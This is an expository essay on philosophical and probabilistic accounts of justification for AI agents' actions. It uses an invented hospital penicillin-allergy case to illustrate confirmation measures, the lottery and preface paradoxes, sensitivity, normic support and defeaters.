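# Formal accounts of justification for the actions of AI systems

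## What can be justified, and a case to follow

A belief or an action is justified when adequate reasons support it. Epistemology, the theory of knowledge, studies what justifies beliefs, while ethics and the theory of practical reason study what justifies actions. Both questions now arise for artificial intelligence because developers build AI agents, which not only answer questions but also take actions such as placing an order, sending a payment or changing a record. An agent can be technically able to take an action, and have good evidence about the situation, and still lack a justification for taking it. Formal accounts of justification are attempts to state exactly what is missing, with numbers where possible.

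All of these accounts share some terms. A *claim* is a statement that can be true or false and that an action may rely on. *Evidence* is information that bears on whether a claim is true, and it *supports* the claim when it counts in the claim's favour. Evidence can support a false claim. For example, smoke in a theatre supports the claim that the theatre is on fire, at least until somebody finds the stage machine producing the smoke.

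### Beliefs, actions and agents

Suppose the manager of that theatre smells smoke and clears the building. People might call her belief, the evacuation or the manager herself justified, and these are different verdicts. A belief or claim has *epistemic justification* when someone properly holds it on the evidence. An action has *practical justification* when the relevant reasons permit or require it. A verdict on the manager also depends on the connection between what she did and the reasons for doing it. If she cleared the building to spoil a rival's first night, the evacuation may still have been the right thing to do, but it sounds odd to say that she was justified in ordering it.

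The oddity comes from two different uses of the word "reason". A *normative reason* is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not it moves anyone. A *motivating reason* is the consideration in the light of which an agent in fact acted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates them with the case of a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. That the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason for it. A corrupt Chancellor might bring in the very same tax because it will profit her husband's low-sugar drinks company, and that consideration, though it moves her, is no reason for her as Chancellor to do it. (Whether AI systems have motivating reasons at all is a matter of dispute.)

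A normative reason can also be outweighed. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) uses a stock example from the ethical literature, in which you can either keep a promise to meet a friend for dinner or save a drowning child. You must save the child, but the promise is still a reason to go to dinner, and it helps explain why you feel you owe your friend an apology. So "there is a reason to do it" is a weaker claim than "doing it is justified", and an agent that can cite a reason has established only the weaker claim.

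Knoks and Slavkovik also sort normative words into classes: "right", "wrong" and "required" describe the available actions, "good" and "bad" evaluate them, and "justified" belongs with "fitting" and "appropriate", which apply primarily to an agent's *response* to a situation. Someone who gives money to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying responds fittingly, while someone who gives the same sum because most doctors have brown eyes does not, even though the money does the same good. This classification explains the verdict on the theatre manager well, but it doesn't cover all of ordinary usage. Knoks and Slavkovik themselves call it unjustified to go to dinner while the child drowns, which is a verdict on the act whatever the diner's motive. It seems safer to separate verdicts on acts from verdicts on agents and to say each time which is meant.

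A belief can be justified even when acting on it is not. For example, a man may know for certain that his neighbours are away and that their back door is unlocked, but that does not permit him to go in.

A harder example comes from the philosopher Judith Thomson. You get home and flip the light switch. Through a coincidence that nobody could have foreseen, this causes a small lightning flash in the house next door and badly burns your neighbour. Your belief that the switch would only turn on the light had excellent support. Thomson thought that you still ought not to have flipped it, since the burn counts strongly against doing so. Many people find this hard to accept. Some philosophers, known as perspectivists, avoid this conclusion by holding that a fact bears on what you ought to do only if it lies within your epistemic perspective, meaning that you know it, could know it, or reasonably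 believe it.

One argument for perspectivism is that reasons must be able to guide us, and a fact we are unaware of cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this depends on what "able" means. In one sense, I am able to drive even when my car is several miles away. In the same sense, a fact I am unaware of is able to guide me, because it would if I learned of it. The argument needs a stricter sense, in which I am able to drive only when my car is at hand, and it is unclear why anyone should accept that reasons must be able to guide us in that sense.

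Other philosophers accept both answers. *Objective* reasons are the facts that count for or against an action, which an informed adviser would take into account, and relative to these you should have left the switch alone. *Subjective* reasons are the things you believe that might make it reasonable to act, and relative to these you did nothing wrong. People seek the objective answer when they deliberate or give advice, but rely more on the subjective one when they judge whether someone was rational or blameworthy. An agent that has to act before all the facts are in can only work from the evidence it has, so the evidence-relative question is the one that matters when it decides, and the objective question matters again when somebody reviews the result.

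The reverse failure, a right act on a bad belief, is just as common. Suppose a gambler believes on a hunch that Pegasus will win the Grand National, places a large bet, and collects. The fact that Pegasus would win favoured the bet, but the gambler had no grounds for believing it. The philosopher John Hyman uses this case to argue that a fact guides you only if you know it. The point extends to a man who glances at a clock that, unknown to him, has stopped at five, and leaves for his appointment believing it is five. It happens to be five, so his belief is true and justified, but it is true only by luck. Dustin Locke disagrees that guidance requires knowledge. He imagines a driver in a district full of barn façades who heads for the one real barn, and argues that the fact that it is a barn can guide the driver even though, on the usual view, he does not know that it is one. On either view,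 a good result is poor evidence that the thinking behind it was sound, even when an automated agent has had a long run of good results.

### Explanation and excuse

Othello kills Desdemona because he believes Iago's lie that she has been unfaithful. His belief explains the killing, and her supposed infidelity motivates him. Even if infidelity could favour murder, Desdemona is faithful, so no normative reason favours the killing. We can therefore have a perfect explanation of an act that nothing justifies. Similarly, engineers could trace every computation by which a system reached a decision and still not know whether the decision was good.

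Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish explaining an algorithmic decision, which describes how the system reached it, from justifying it, which gives reasons that aim to make it acceptable. They hold that people will find such systems acceptable only if those who receive the decisions see them as justified. This defines justification as something one person offers another, which is useful but differs from practical justification as defined above. A patient may accept a bad reason or reject a good one, and neither response changes what the reasons permit.

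J. L. Austin's *A Plea for Excuses* (1956) is the classic treatment of how excuses differ from justifications. Someone accused of doing something bad offers a justification if he admits that he did it but argues that it was good, or at least permissible in the circumstances. He offers an excuse if he admits that it was bad but argues that it is not fair to say baldly that he did it, because somebody nudged him, for example, or it was partly an accident. In Austin's example of a dropped tea-tray, "an emotional storm was about to break out" is a justification and "there was a wasp" is an excuse. In a graver case, a man who objects to the word "murdered" may say that he killed in battle, which is a justification, or that the killing was accidental, though reckless, which is an excuse.

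Austin did not think the border between justification and excuse was tidy. Someone who pleads provocation may mean that passion kept him from acting fully of his own accord, which is an excuse, or that the injury entitled him to retaliate, which is a justification. Austin also observes that an excuse usually does not clear the person completely, since someone who has broken your dish may have no better defence than clumsiness. Baron, in *Excuses, Excuses*, notes that justifications and excuses both exculpate, unlike diplomatic immunity, and that philosophers have found it hard to agree on how the two differ. Gardner, in *The Mark of Responsibility*, considers an excuse second best because offering one means admitting defeat, although it still accounts for the act in terms of reasons.

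The light switch case raised part of this difficulty. On Thomson's view, you did wrong in flipping the switch but have a very good excuse, while perspectivists hold, on the same facts, that you did nothing wrong and need no excuse. When a developer says of a harmful action that the system "could not have known", the developer may mean that the action was right on the evidence, or that it was wrong but nobody is to blame. The difference matters because only an admission of wrong gives anyone a reason to change what the system does next time.

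### How the question entered AI research

The gap between explaining a program and justifying it is an old concern in computing. Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* examined programs that gave expert advice and produced explanations by translating their code, or a trace of its execution, into English. Such a program could report what it did but not why that was reasonable, because its programmers had used the relevant knowledge while writing the program but left it out of the code. Swartout's system, XPLAIN, generated programs automatically from abstract goals and facts about the field, and recorded the steps so that it could produce the missing justifications from them. In one trial, it rebuilt large parts of a program for treatment with digitalis, a heart drug.

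Many AI researchers now take for granted a definition from a 2017 survey by Biran and Cotton, which Knoks and Slavkovik quote as typical of the field. On this definition, a justification explains why a decision is a good one, and it "may or may not do so by explaining how it was made". The second half is important because it allows a justification that has no connection with the process behind the decision. One system could make the decision, and another program could supply good reasons for it.

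Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, asked for more. His example is a man who drives a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital, speeding, running red lights and at one point driving on a sidewalk, while taking care not to hit anyone. Afterwards the driver says that he thought his friend's life was in danger and that this mattered more than traffic law. Langley wanted machines that could defend themselves in the same manner, and he defined three abilities:

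- A system has *explainable agency* if it can provide, on request, the reasons for its activities.
- It has *normative agency* if, to the extent possible, it follows the norms of its society.
- It has *justified agency* if it follows society's norms and explains its activities in those terms.

Langley then conjectured that any system with explainable and normative agency will also have justified agency, with no further mechanisms. He meant this as an empirical hypothesis rather than a truth by definition, since norms might need richer explanations than goals do. He proposed to test it in driving simulators by adding each ability separately to an existing system, then checking whether the combination gives acceptable answers.

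Langley also did not count plausible after-the-fact rationalisations. He required the account to give real insight into why the agent acted, and concluded that "opaque policies induced from large training sets will not suffice". Read literally, this excludes most AI agents built since, and it conflicts with the looser definition in Biran and Cotton.

His own definition of justified agency also has a gap, because it does not require any evidence for the belief that made the norm apply. Suppose the friend had only a stomach ache and the driver had no good reason to think otherwise. The driver could still cite the norm that saving a life comes before traffic law, and he could report his reasoning with complete honesty. The definition also sets no standard for how much evidence would be enough to warrant driving on a sidewalk.

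### The hospital case

The following case illustrates these questions with numbers. A hospital uses an AI agent that can release drug orders, and the patient gets the drug once the agent releases the order. The agent is considering an order for penicillin. Releasing it relies on the claim "this patient is not allergic", and the evidence for that claim is a negative skin test. The case and all its numbers are invented, and the numbers are not evidence of how accurate real allergy tests are.

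| Quantity | Figure |
|---|---|
| Patients who are allergic to penicillin | 1 in 10 |
| Patients without the allergy whose test is negative | 95% |
| Patients with the allergy whose test is negative | 20% |

The test is informative, but it misses some allergic patients, and the agent cannot tell from a negative result alone whether the patient is one of them. If the agent releases the order and the patient turns out to be allergic, the claim was false although the evidence supported it. If it releases the order without looking at the test and no harm follows, it is like the man who bet on Pegasus. A log showing that the negative result triggered the release would explain the release whether or not the patient turned out to be allergic, but it would not establish whether the agent should have released the order.

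How strongly does a negative test support the claim that this patient is not allergic, given how common the allergy is? How does that support change when further information arrives, and does it matter whether the new information is evidence against the claim or casts doubt on the test? If the record contains several items, which of them does the claim rest on? How much support is enough to release a drug that could do serious harm, and would the same amount be enough for a harmless one? How should the agent weigh the patient's need for treatment against the risk of a reaction? If the software lets the agent release the order, does that give it any authority to do so? If it later states a reason for the release, was that the reason it acted on? If the patient is harmed, who has to answer for the order, and to whom?

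## How strongly evidence supports a claim

Someone who says that a negative skin test supports the claim "this patient is not allergic" could mean that the claim is very probable given the test, or only that the test makes the claim more probable than it was before. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the first meaning *firmness* and the second *increase in firmness*, which philosophers now usually call *relevance*.

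Let P(C) be the probability of a claim C before considering evidence E, and let P(C | E) be its probability given E. E supports C in the sense of firmness if P(C | E) is high, which means at least above one half. E supports C in the sense of relevance if P(C | E) is greater than P(C).

Evidence can make a claim much more probable without making it likely to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) points out that a positive test for a very rare disease can make the disease much more probable than it was, even though the patient is still probably healthy. Writers in this field say that such a test "confirms" the disease, and Skillful Reasoning's *Bayesian Confirmation Theory* warns that the word does not mean "proves".

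Firmness also allows both a piece of evidence and its absence to support the same claim. Imagine that a court asks a forensic psychiatrist about a father suspected of abusing his child. The psychiatrist would take a report of abuse from the child as evidence of guilt, but he would also take a denial as evidence of guilt, because violence might have prompted it. Most people would call this cheating, but firmness allows it because guilt might be more probable than not whatever the child says. Relevance rules it out, because if E raises the probability of C, the absence of E must lower it. An AI agent could make the psychiatrist's mistake without intending to. If it logs "claim supported" whenever the final probability is above some threshold, it will log support after some checks regardless of their results.

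Relevance can't replace firmness, though. Evidence can make a claim far more probable and still leave it too improbable to rely on, so an agent needs to know both how much the evidence changed the claim's probability and how probable the claim is now.

### Measuring support

Bayes' rule gives the final probability:

P(C | E) = P(E | C) × P(C) / P(E)

P(C) is the *prior* probability, P(C | E) is the *posterior* probability, and P(E | C) is how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true.

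Counting patients makes the rule easier to follow. Out of 1,000 patients in the hospital case, 900 are not allergic, and 95% of these, or 855, test negative. Of the 100 allergic patients, 20 test negative. So 855 of the 875 patients who test negative are not allergic, and a negative test raises the probability of "not allergic" from 0.90 to 855/875, or about 0.977. Of the 125 patients who test positive, 80 are allergic, so a positive test raises the probability of "allergic" from 0.10 to 0.64.

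Eells and Fitelson (2000), in *Measuring Confirmation and Evidence*, call the *difference measure*, P(C | E) − P(C), the most standard way to measure how strongly evidence E supports a claim C. It is 0.077 for the negative test and 0.54 for the positive one.

A rival answer is the *likelihood ratio*, which divides the probability of the evidence if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. This is 0.95/0.20 = 4.75 for the negative test and 0.80/0.05 = 16 for the positive test. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. By Bayes' rule, the final odds are the initial odds times the likelihood ratio. "Not allergic" starts at odds of 9 to 1, and a negative test raises them to 42.75 to 1, a probability of 0.977, as before.

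In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician Good prefers to use the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which he calls the *weight of evidence*. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the initial log-odds plus the weight of evidence equals the final log-odds. Alan Turing used the same quantity in wartime codebreaking and measured it in *decibans* (ten times the logarithm to base 10). Good estimates that one deciban, a likelihood ratio of about 5/4, is roughly the smallest weight of evidence that people can perceive.

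Another measure, Z, divides the increase in probability by the largest possible increase, which gives the share of the doubt that the evidence removed.

| | Negative test, for "not allergic" | Positive test, for "allergic" |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Posterior probability | 0.977 | 0.64 |
| Difference | 0.077 | 0.54 |
| Likelihood ratio | 4.75 | 16 |
| Weight of evidence (decibans) | 6.8 | 12.0 |
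| Z | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The positive test gives the larger increase in probability but the lower final probability. It is stronger evidence by the likelihood ratio but weaker by Z, because it leaves 40% of the original doubt while the negative test leaves 23%.

These measures agree about which evidence is stronger when you compare different evidence for one claim from one starting probability, because each measure then rises with the posterior probability. They diverge when the claims or the starting probabilities differ. A claim that starts at 0.90 can gain at most 0.10, so on the difference measure no evidence for it can match a middling test of a claim that starts at 0.50. Good thinks this disqualifies the difference measure. A rise from 1/2 to 3/4 and a rise from 3/4 to certainty are both differences of 1/4, but evidence that makes a claim certain seems far stronger.

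The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the choice of measure to principles that look harmless one at a time:

- If two pieces of evidence are independent of each other, both when the claim is true and when it is false, then already having one of them doesn't change how strongly the other supports the claim. Only the likelihood ratio, or something that ranks cases in the same order, satisfies this.
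- Of two claims, given the same evidence, the better supported is the one on which that evidence was more probable. This leads to the ratio P(C | E)/P(C).
- Weakening a claim from "C" to "C or D", where C and D can't both be true, increases its support exactly when the evidence makes D more probable. This leads to the difference measure.

Given some basic assumptions, no two of these principles are compatible. There is some consensus against the simple ratio in the middle item, but the other measures all have defenders. Zalabardo defends the likelihood ratio by setting three conditions that it meets and three rival measures do not, an argument Roche discusses in *Confirmation, increase in probability, and the likelihood ratio measure*. Crupi and Tentori defend Z, which they derive from the idea that support is a partial version of logical entailment. Hájek and Joyce suggest that the measures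 may capture different, complementary notions of support.

This last view seems right for practical purposes. An agent's record of a decision could include both the likelihood ratio, which describes the test, and the posterior probability, which is how probable the claim is given the evidence. If the record only has the words "strong support", readers have to guess which of the two they describe.

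### Where the prior comes from

The usual objection to all of this is that the answer depends on the prior. Here is the same negative test in three groups of patients, again with invented figures:

| Share of the group with the allergy | "Not allergic" before the test | After a negative test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.99 | 0.998 | 0.008 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.90 | 0.977 | 0.077 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.50 | 0.826 | 0.326 |

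If two people with different priors can reach different conclusions from the same evidence, their conclusions seem to be partly a matter of taste.

Bayesians, who hold that rational degrees of belief obey the rules of probability, have several replies. One is that the likelihood ratio is 4.75 in every row, so two doctors who disagree about how common the allergy is can still agree about what the test contributed. Good also reports Turing's result that evidence has, on average, a positive weight in favour of the truth, unless it has no bearing on the claim. In the hospital case, the test gives an average of 5.8 decibans in favour of "not allergic" for a patient without the allergy, and 8.3 decibans in favour of "allergic" for a patient with it. So people who start with very different degrees of belief should tend to converge as good evidence comes in, provided that each new item is independent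 of the last and nobody started out certain.

This reply helps only partly. The agent may have to decide after one test, long before opinions converge. The ratio may also depend on a prior. If the test misses mild allergies more often than severe ones, the 20% figure depends on how common mild allergies are among the patients.

*Permissive* Bayesians (or subjectivists) accept the objection's premise but deny that it is a problem. They think the rules of probability are the only clear constraint on rational degrees of belief, so people with different priors can all be rational. *Objective* Bayesians think rationality requires more, perhaps enough to leave a single correct prior. Carnap began as an objective Bayesian. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, he wanted an "initial" probability, fixed before any observation, that excludes no possibility and treats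 individuals alike unless something distinguishes them.

A small example shows why this is not enough. Suppose four patients are to take a new drug, and each will either tolerate it or not, which makes 16 possible outcomes. After the first two tolerate it, how probable is it that the third will? If all 16 outcomes start out equally probable, the answer is 1/2, the same as before anyone took the drug. If instead the five possible *totals* (none of the four tolerate it, one does, and so on) start out equally probable, and each total's probability is divided equally among the outcomes that produce it, the answer is 3/4. Both priors treat the patients alike, so this kind of symmetry doesn't determine which to use. Carnap eventually picked the prior based on totals because it allows learning from experience. That is a sensible reason, but it is hard to call it purely logical. Many philosophers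 now regard the difficulties of the logical approach as insurmountable.

The hospital's agent is in a better position than this because it can take its prior from records of how many patients are allergic. However, that prior depends on which patients are counted. Good notes that an accused person has a much smaller initial probability of guilt when considered as a random member of the human race than as a resident of the town where the crime took place. Similarly, a patient's prior probability of allergy can be 1 in 10 when she is considered as a hospital patient and 1 in 2 when she is considered as someone whose doctor sent her for testing after a rash. The more specific group is usually the better choice if the hospital has reliable figures for it, but figures for small groups tend to be poor. I don't think any formula removes this choice, so whoever configures the agent should make it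 openly.

### Three cases against high probability

If these difficulties were solved, the agent would know exactly how probable its claim is. It is natural to think that a belief is then justified if the probability is high enough. The following principles all look plausible:

1. If a claim is probable enough on your evidence, say at least 0.99, you are justified in believing it.
2. If you are justified in believing one claim and justified in believing another, you are justified in believing both together. (This is *closure under conjunction*.)
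3. You are never justified in believing a contradiction.

The *lottery paradox*, which Henry Kyburg published in 1961, shows that these principles can't all be true. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing, so by principle 1 you are justified in believing of each ticket that it will lose. By repeated use of principle 2, you are justified in believing that all of the tickets will lose. But you know that one will win, so you are justified in believing a contradiction. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because any threshold short of certainty fails in a large enough lottery.

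Carnap had published a variant in 1950 that is closer to this subject. He worried about the consequences of *acting* as if highly probable statements were certain, whatever one believes.

David Makinson's *preface paradox* (1965) raises the same problem without a lottery. An author has carefully checked every statement in her book, so she is justified in believing each one. She also knows that careful authors, herself included, have always made mistakes, so she writes in the preface that some errors surely remain. That belief seems justified too. But her beliefs can't all be true, and closure under conjunction again gives her a contradiction. Unlike in the lottery, nobody would deny that she is justified in believing the individual statements, which are about as well supported as human beliefs get.

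The arithmetic behind the preface paradox matters for any agent that chains many steps. If 100 independent claims each have a probability of 0.99, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 0.37. Once a chain of such claims reaches 69, it is more likely than not to contain an error. For all 100 claims to be true with a probability of 0.99, each would need a probability of about 0.9999. If the claims are not independent, the joint probability could be anything from 0 to 0.99, and it can't be determined from the individual probabilities alone.

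The same thing happens across patients. After a negative test, the claim "this patient is not allergic" has a probability of 0.977. If the agent releases penicillin to 100 such patients, with independent results, the chance that none of them is allergic is about 0.10, and on average about two will be. A reviewer who looks at the orders one by one might find nothing wrong with any of them.

The third case, from the philosopher L. J. Cohen, is about a single person. A thousand people watched a rodeo, but only 499 paid, and the other 501 got in without paying. The organiser issued no tickets. He picks a spectator at random and sues him for the price of admission. The argument then goes:

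1. A civil court should find for the claimant if his claim is more probable than not.
2. The only evidence about this spectator is that he was one of the 1,000, of whom 501 did not pay.
3. So the probability that he did not pay is 0.501.
4. So the court should order him to pay.

Almost everyone finds this conclusion unacceptable. The same argument would succeed against each of the 1,000 spectators, so the organiser could collect a second fee from the 499 who paid, as well as one from everyone who didn't. Step 3 is difficult to deny, because it is hard to see what else the probability would be, given that evidence. The problem also doesn't seem to be that 0.501 is too close to even, because it would still seem wrong to find against a particular man on such evidence if 990 of the 1,000 had got in free. Yet courts do find against people on the word of one eyewitness, who may well be wrong more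 often than 1 time in 100.

### Keeping the threshold

Kyburg's own answer to the lottery paradox was to keep the threshold and give up closure under conjunction. You are justified in believing of each ticket that it will lose, but not that all of them will. This is reasonable because every claim you add to a conjunction adds its own risk of error. The approach is also sensible in the preface case and for long chains of steps, where an agent has to calculate the joint probability rather than assume that a series of acceptable steps is acceptable as a whole.

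The philosopher Martin Smith points out in *What Else Justification Could Be* that a threshold allows you to be justified in holding a set of beliefs that you *know* can't all be true. Some philosophers have tried to avoid this by adding a condition to the threshold. Lehrer, for example, required a claim to be more probable than any other claim that counts against it. In the lottery, "ticket 1 will lose" counts slightly against "ticket 2 will lose", because it reduces the latter's probability from 999/1,000 to 998/999. The two claims are initially equally probable, so neither meets Lehrer's condition and the paradox goes away. But Douven and Williamson argued in 2006 that a broad class of repairs like this ends up requiring a probability of 1, which would leave us with almost no justified beliefs.

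Carnap took the more drastic view that a rational reconstruction of someone's beliefs should use numerical probabilities and leave out all-or-nothing acceptance. If nobody accepts anything outright, no accepted beliefs can conflict. This may suit a machine better than a person. But the agent must still either release the order or hold it, which leaves the question of how probable a claim must be before the agent acts on it.

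Neither Kyburg's answer nor Carnap's explains what is wrong with suing the spectator. The lawsuit concerns a single claim about one man, not a conjunction of claims.

### Sensitivity to the truth

Another diagnosis is that the statistics about the crowd have no connection with what this man did. If he had paid, the organiser would have had practically the same evidence against him. Evidence is *sensitive* to a claim if it would have been different had the claim been false. An eyewitness who saw the man climb the fence usually provides sensitive evidence, because she would not have seen him climbing if he had paid at the gate.

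Sensitivity also explains a puzzle about Bob, who has one ticket in a local lottery with 100 tickets and one in a national lottery with a million. He has just heard a television announcer read out somebody else's number as the local winner, but he has not yet seen the national draw. It seems reasonable for him to throw away only his local ticket, yet that ticket may be *more* likely to have won. It had a 1 in 100 chance of winning, so if announcers misread a winning number more often than 1 time in 10,000, the chance that his ticket won and was misread is above one in a million. The tickets differ in that a local win would normally have changed what Bob heard, while a national win would have changed nothing he has heard so far.

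Smith replies by changing the story slightly so that Bob did win the local lottery, but the announcer hallucinated and read out a different number. Bob's evidence is no longer sensitive, because he heard what he would have heard if he had lost. But it is just as reasonable for him to throw the ticket away, and we would pity him rather than call him careless. So sensitivity can't be what justifies his belief that he lost.

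The hospital case has a similar problem, since a false negative is not sensitive evidence and the agent can't tell it from a true negative. Sensitivity depends on facts outside the agent's evidence, so it is more useful for designing tests or reviewing decisions than for making decisions.

Sensitivity also gives strange results about closely related claims. Suppose that the patient is not allergic, and that the test would have come back positive if she were. The negative result is then sensitive to the claim "she is not allergic". But it is not sensitive to "this is not a false negative", even though that follows logically from the first claim, because a false negative would still be a negative result. It would be odd for an agent to report that the patient has no allergy but that it can't rule out a false negative.

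### Normic support

Smith's own account starts from a computer whose background colour depends on a random number. Of a million possible numbers, 999,999 make it blue and one makes it red. You set the computer up and leave without looking, so your evidence is that there is a 99.9999% chance of blue. Bruce knows nothing about the random number, but he walks in and sees a blue screen. He probably runs a higher risk of error than you do, because he could be hallucinating or coloured light could be shining on the screen. Yet Bruce can simply say "it's blue", while you ought to say that it is overwhelmingly likely to be blue and that you have not seen it.

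The difference, on this account, is in what would need explaining. If Bruce turned out to be wrong, there would have to be some story about his eyes or the lighting. If you turned out to be wrong, there would be nothing to explain, because the red number was as ordinary an outcome as any other. Smith says that Bruce's evidence gives *normic support* to his belief and that yours does not. To define the term, he ranks possible worlds by how normal they are:

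- Evidence E normically supports a claim C if the most normal worlds in which E is true and C is false are less normal than the most normal worlds in which both are true.

"Normal" here means needing no special explanation, rather than frequent. A man may normally get home by six even though roadworks have delayed him every day this month, because only his late arrivals need an explanation.

Smith proposes that a belief is justified only if the evidence normically supports it, which means that if the belief were false despite the evidence, that would need special explanation. You are then not justified in believing that your lottery ticket will lose, because a win would need no such explanation. The lottery paradox therefore does not arise. Bob is justified in believing that he lost the local lottery even when the announcer hallucinated, because an announcer's error would need explaining.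 In the rodeo case, the figures do not normically support the claim that a particular spectator didn't pay, because nobody would need to explain why he had paid. A sincere eyewitness's report that he climbed the fence would support the claim, because a false report would need explaining.

Normic support is also closed under conjunction, and a conjunction has exactly as much of it as its weakest part. This creates a problem for the account. Smith imagines inviting fifty guests to dinner, all of whom have accepted. Each is 90% likely to come, and if any guest failed to come there would be a reason, such as a cold or a car accident. So his evidence normically supports the claim that all fifty will come, even though the probability of that is about 1 in 200 if their attendance is independent.

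Smith considers two views. On a hybrid view, justification requires both normic support and a reasonably high probability, so closure fails in cases like the dinner party. He is more interested in a radical view on which a belief can be justified however improbable it is, partly because it would be very strange to accept that each guest will come but not that they all will. For an AI agent, the radical view looks dangerous, and the hybrid view is much safer, though less elegant. On the radical view, an agent that chains 100 steps, each with normic support and a probability of 0.99, would be justified in believing that the whole chain is correct when it probably isn't.

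The account also seems too strict about chance. In *Justification, Normalcy and Randomness*, Smith discusses 100 fair coins about to be flipped, a puzzle that he says has no obvious solution. The probability that they will all land heads is less than one in a million trillion trillion. But if the coins are fair, all heads is no less normal than any other sequence. So on the normic account, you are justified in believing that all heads is extremely unlikely, but not in believing that it won't happen. Smith had considered a similar case in his earlier paper, about a woman who might win her local lottery fifty years running. He suggested that we rule such things out because people are biased against believing that chance produces patterns. People may well have this bias, but a critic can reply that someone who wants true beliefs should prefer the ones that are almost certain to be true.

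It is also unclear what the normic account implies about the skin test, because the answer depends on why the test misses one allergic patient in five. If it misses them because they have taken antihistamines, every false negative has an explanation, and a negative result normically supports "not allergic". If it misses them purely at random, a false negative needs no explanation, and a negative result does not provide that support.

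### Acting against one person on group statistics

These accounts of justification disagree most when a system acts against someone because of a group they belong to. Suppose a bank has 1,000 accounts that were all opened through one website, and its investigators have good reason to think that 990 of them belong to fraudsters, but don't know which. An AI agent that can freeze accounts looks at one of them and has no other information about it.

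The probability that this customer is a fraudster is 0.99, so on the threshold view the agent is justified in believing it. The agent is also justified in believing the same about each of the 1,000 customers, although it knows that ten of them are honest. On the sensitivity view the belief is not justified, because an honest customer's file would look the same. It is not justified on the normic view either, because an honest customer among the 1,000 would need no special explanation. On both of these views, the agent should look for evidence in the customer's own account, such as payments from stolen cards. Legal theorists who favour sensitivity also argue that freezing the accounts of honest and dishonest customers alike weakens the incentive to be honest, since honesty no longer protects a customer.

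"Merely statistical" evidence is harder to identify than it seems. The skin test's error rates are also statistics about groups of patients, but the test is more than merely statistical evidence because each result depends on the patient's own body. A machine-learning model's fraud score may combine both kinds of evidence. It may draw on a series of tiny trial payments, which fraud produces, and on a postcode, which fraudsters only tend to share. One cannot tell from a score of 0.99 how much the postcode contributed to it.

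Insisting on individual evidence can also seem perverse. In the group where only 1 in 100 patients has the allergy, an *untested* patient has a 0.99 probability of not being allergic, compared with 0.977 for a patient from the general group with a negative test. If all that matters is how likely penicillin is to harm the patient, it would be strange to prefer giving it to the tested patient merely because the evidence comes from her own test. So the demand for individual evidence probably does not apply equally to every action. It is most convincing where the action treats someone as having done wrong. Freezing the account does that, and each of the ten honest customers could complain that the agent had looked at nothing they did.

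## Support that can be defeated by further information

A probability of 0.977 measures how far the hospital's agent should trust the claim that its patient is not allergic, but it doesn't show what the claim depends on. A doctor who relied on the same skin test could explain why a negative result counts against an allergy and which discoveries would make her stop relying on it. Philosophers and computer scientists represent this information by treating support as an argument whose parts people can challenge separately.

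Stephen Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958) gave the standard list of parts. Besides the claim itself, there are five:

| Part | Role | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The facts the argument starts from | The skin test was negative |
| Warrant | The general rule that leads from the data to the claim | Patients who test negative are usually not allergic |
| Backing | The grounds for trusting the warrant | Records of how often the test is right |
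| Qualifier | How firmly the argument asserts the claim | "Very probably" |
| Rebuttal | The circumstances in which the warrant fails | Unless she has reacted severely to penicillin before, or took a drug that hides skin reactions |

The idea of a rebuttal came partly from law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, Toulmin built on H. L. A. Hart's observation that exceptional circumstances can defeat the claim that a contract exists, even when the facts meet the standard definition of one.

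Records usually omit the warrant. A log entry that reads "test negative, order released" contains the data and the outcome, but a reviewer can't tell whether the agent applied a rule about skin tests or releases any order with a test result attached. A separate problem is that Toulmin's last row combines two discoveries that damage the argument in different ways.

### Two kinds of defeater

Reasoning is *defeasible* if further information, called a *defeater*, can remove or weaken the support for its conclusion. Someone who has seen many swans, all of them white, may conclude that all swans are white. If she then sees a black swan, she must give up the conclusion, although everything she believed about the earlier swans is still true. In a deductive argument, by contrast, you can't reject the conclusion without rejecting a premise. Pollock points out in *Defeasible Reasoning* that most good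 reasoning is defeasible. The agent's argument from the skin test is a common type that he calls the statistical syllogism: this is an A, and an A is very probably a B, so this is a B.

Pollock distinguishes two kinds of defeater:

- A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think that the conclusion is false.
- An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the premises show the conclusion to be true in this case. It need not be a reason to think the conclusion false.

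Suppose you have concluded that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, tells you that not all of them are, which rebuts your conclusion. Then Simon, whom you trust, tells you that Herbert is incompetent. This gives you no reason to think that all swans are white, since an incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident. But you no longer have a reason to believe Herbert, so Simon's remark undercuts the support that Herbert's statement provided.

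In the hospital case, a note of an earlier severe reaction to penicillin rebuts the claim "this patient is not allergic" without implying that the skin test was faulty. If the agent instead discovers that the patient was taking antihistamines, which can suppress skin reactions, this undercuts the test. Her negative result then means little, but the discovery doesn't suggest that she has the allergy. A pharmacy record showing that she stopped the drug long enough before the test would restore the support, although the record has nothing to do with penicillin.

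The two kinds of defeater also affect probabilities differently. If antihistamines suppress every skin reaction, a patient on them will test negative whether or not she is allergic. The likelihood ratio falls from 4.75 to 1, and the probability that she is not allergic returns from 0.977 to 0.90, where it was before the test. The antihistamines can't lower it further, but a rebutting defeater can. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 30% of allergic patients have a note of an earlier severe reaction, compared with 1% of other patients, and that the note and the test are independent once we know whether the patient is allergic. The note then divides the odds of "not allergic" by 30, from 42.75 to 1 to about 1.4 to 1, a probability of 0.59. If the patient both has the note and was taking antihistamines, the probability is 0.23.

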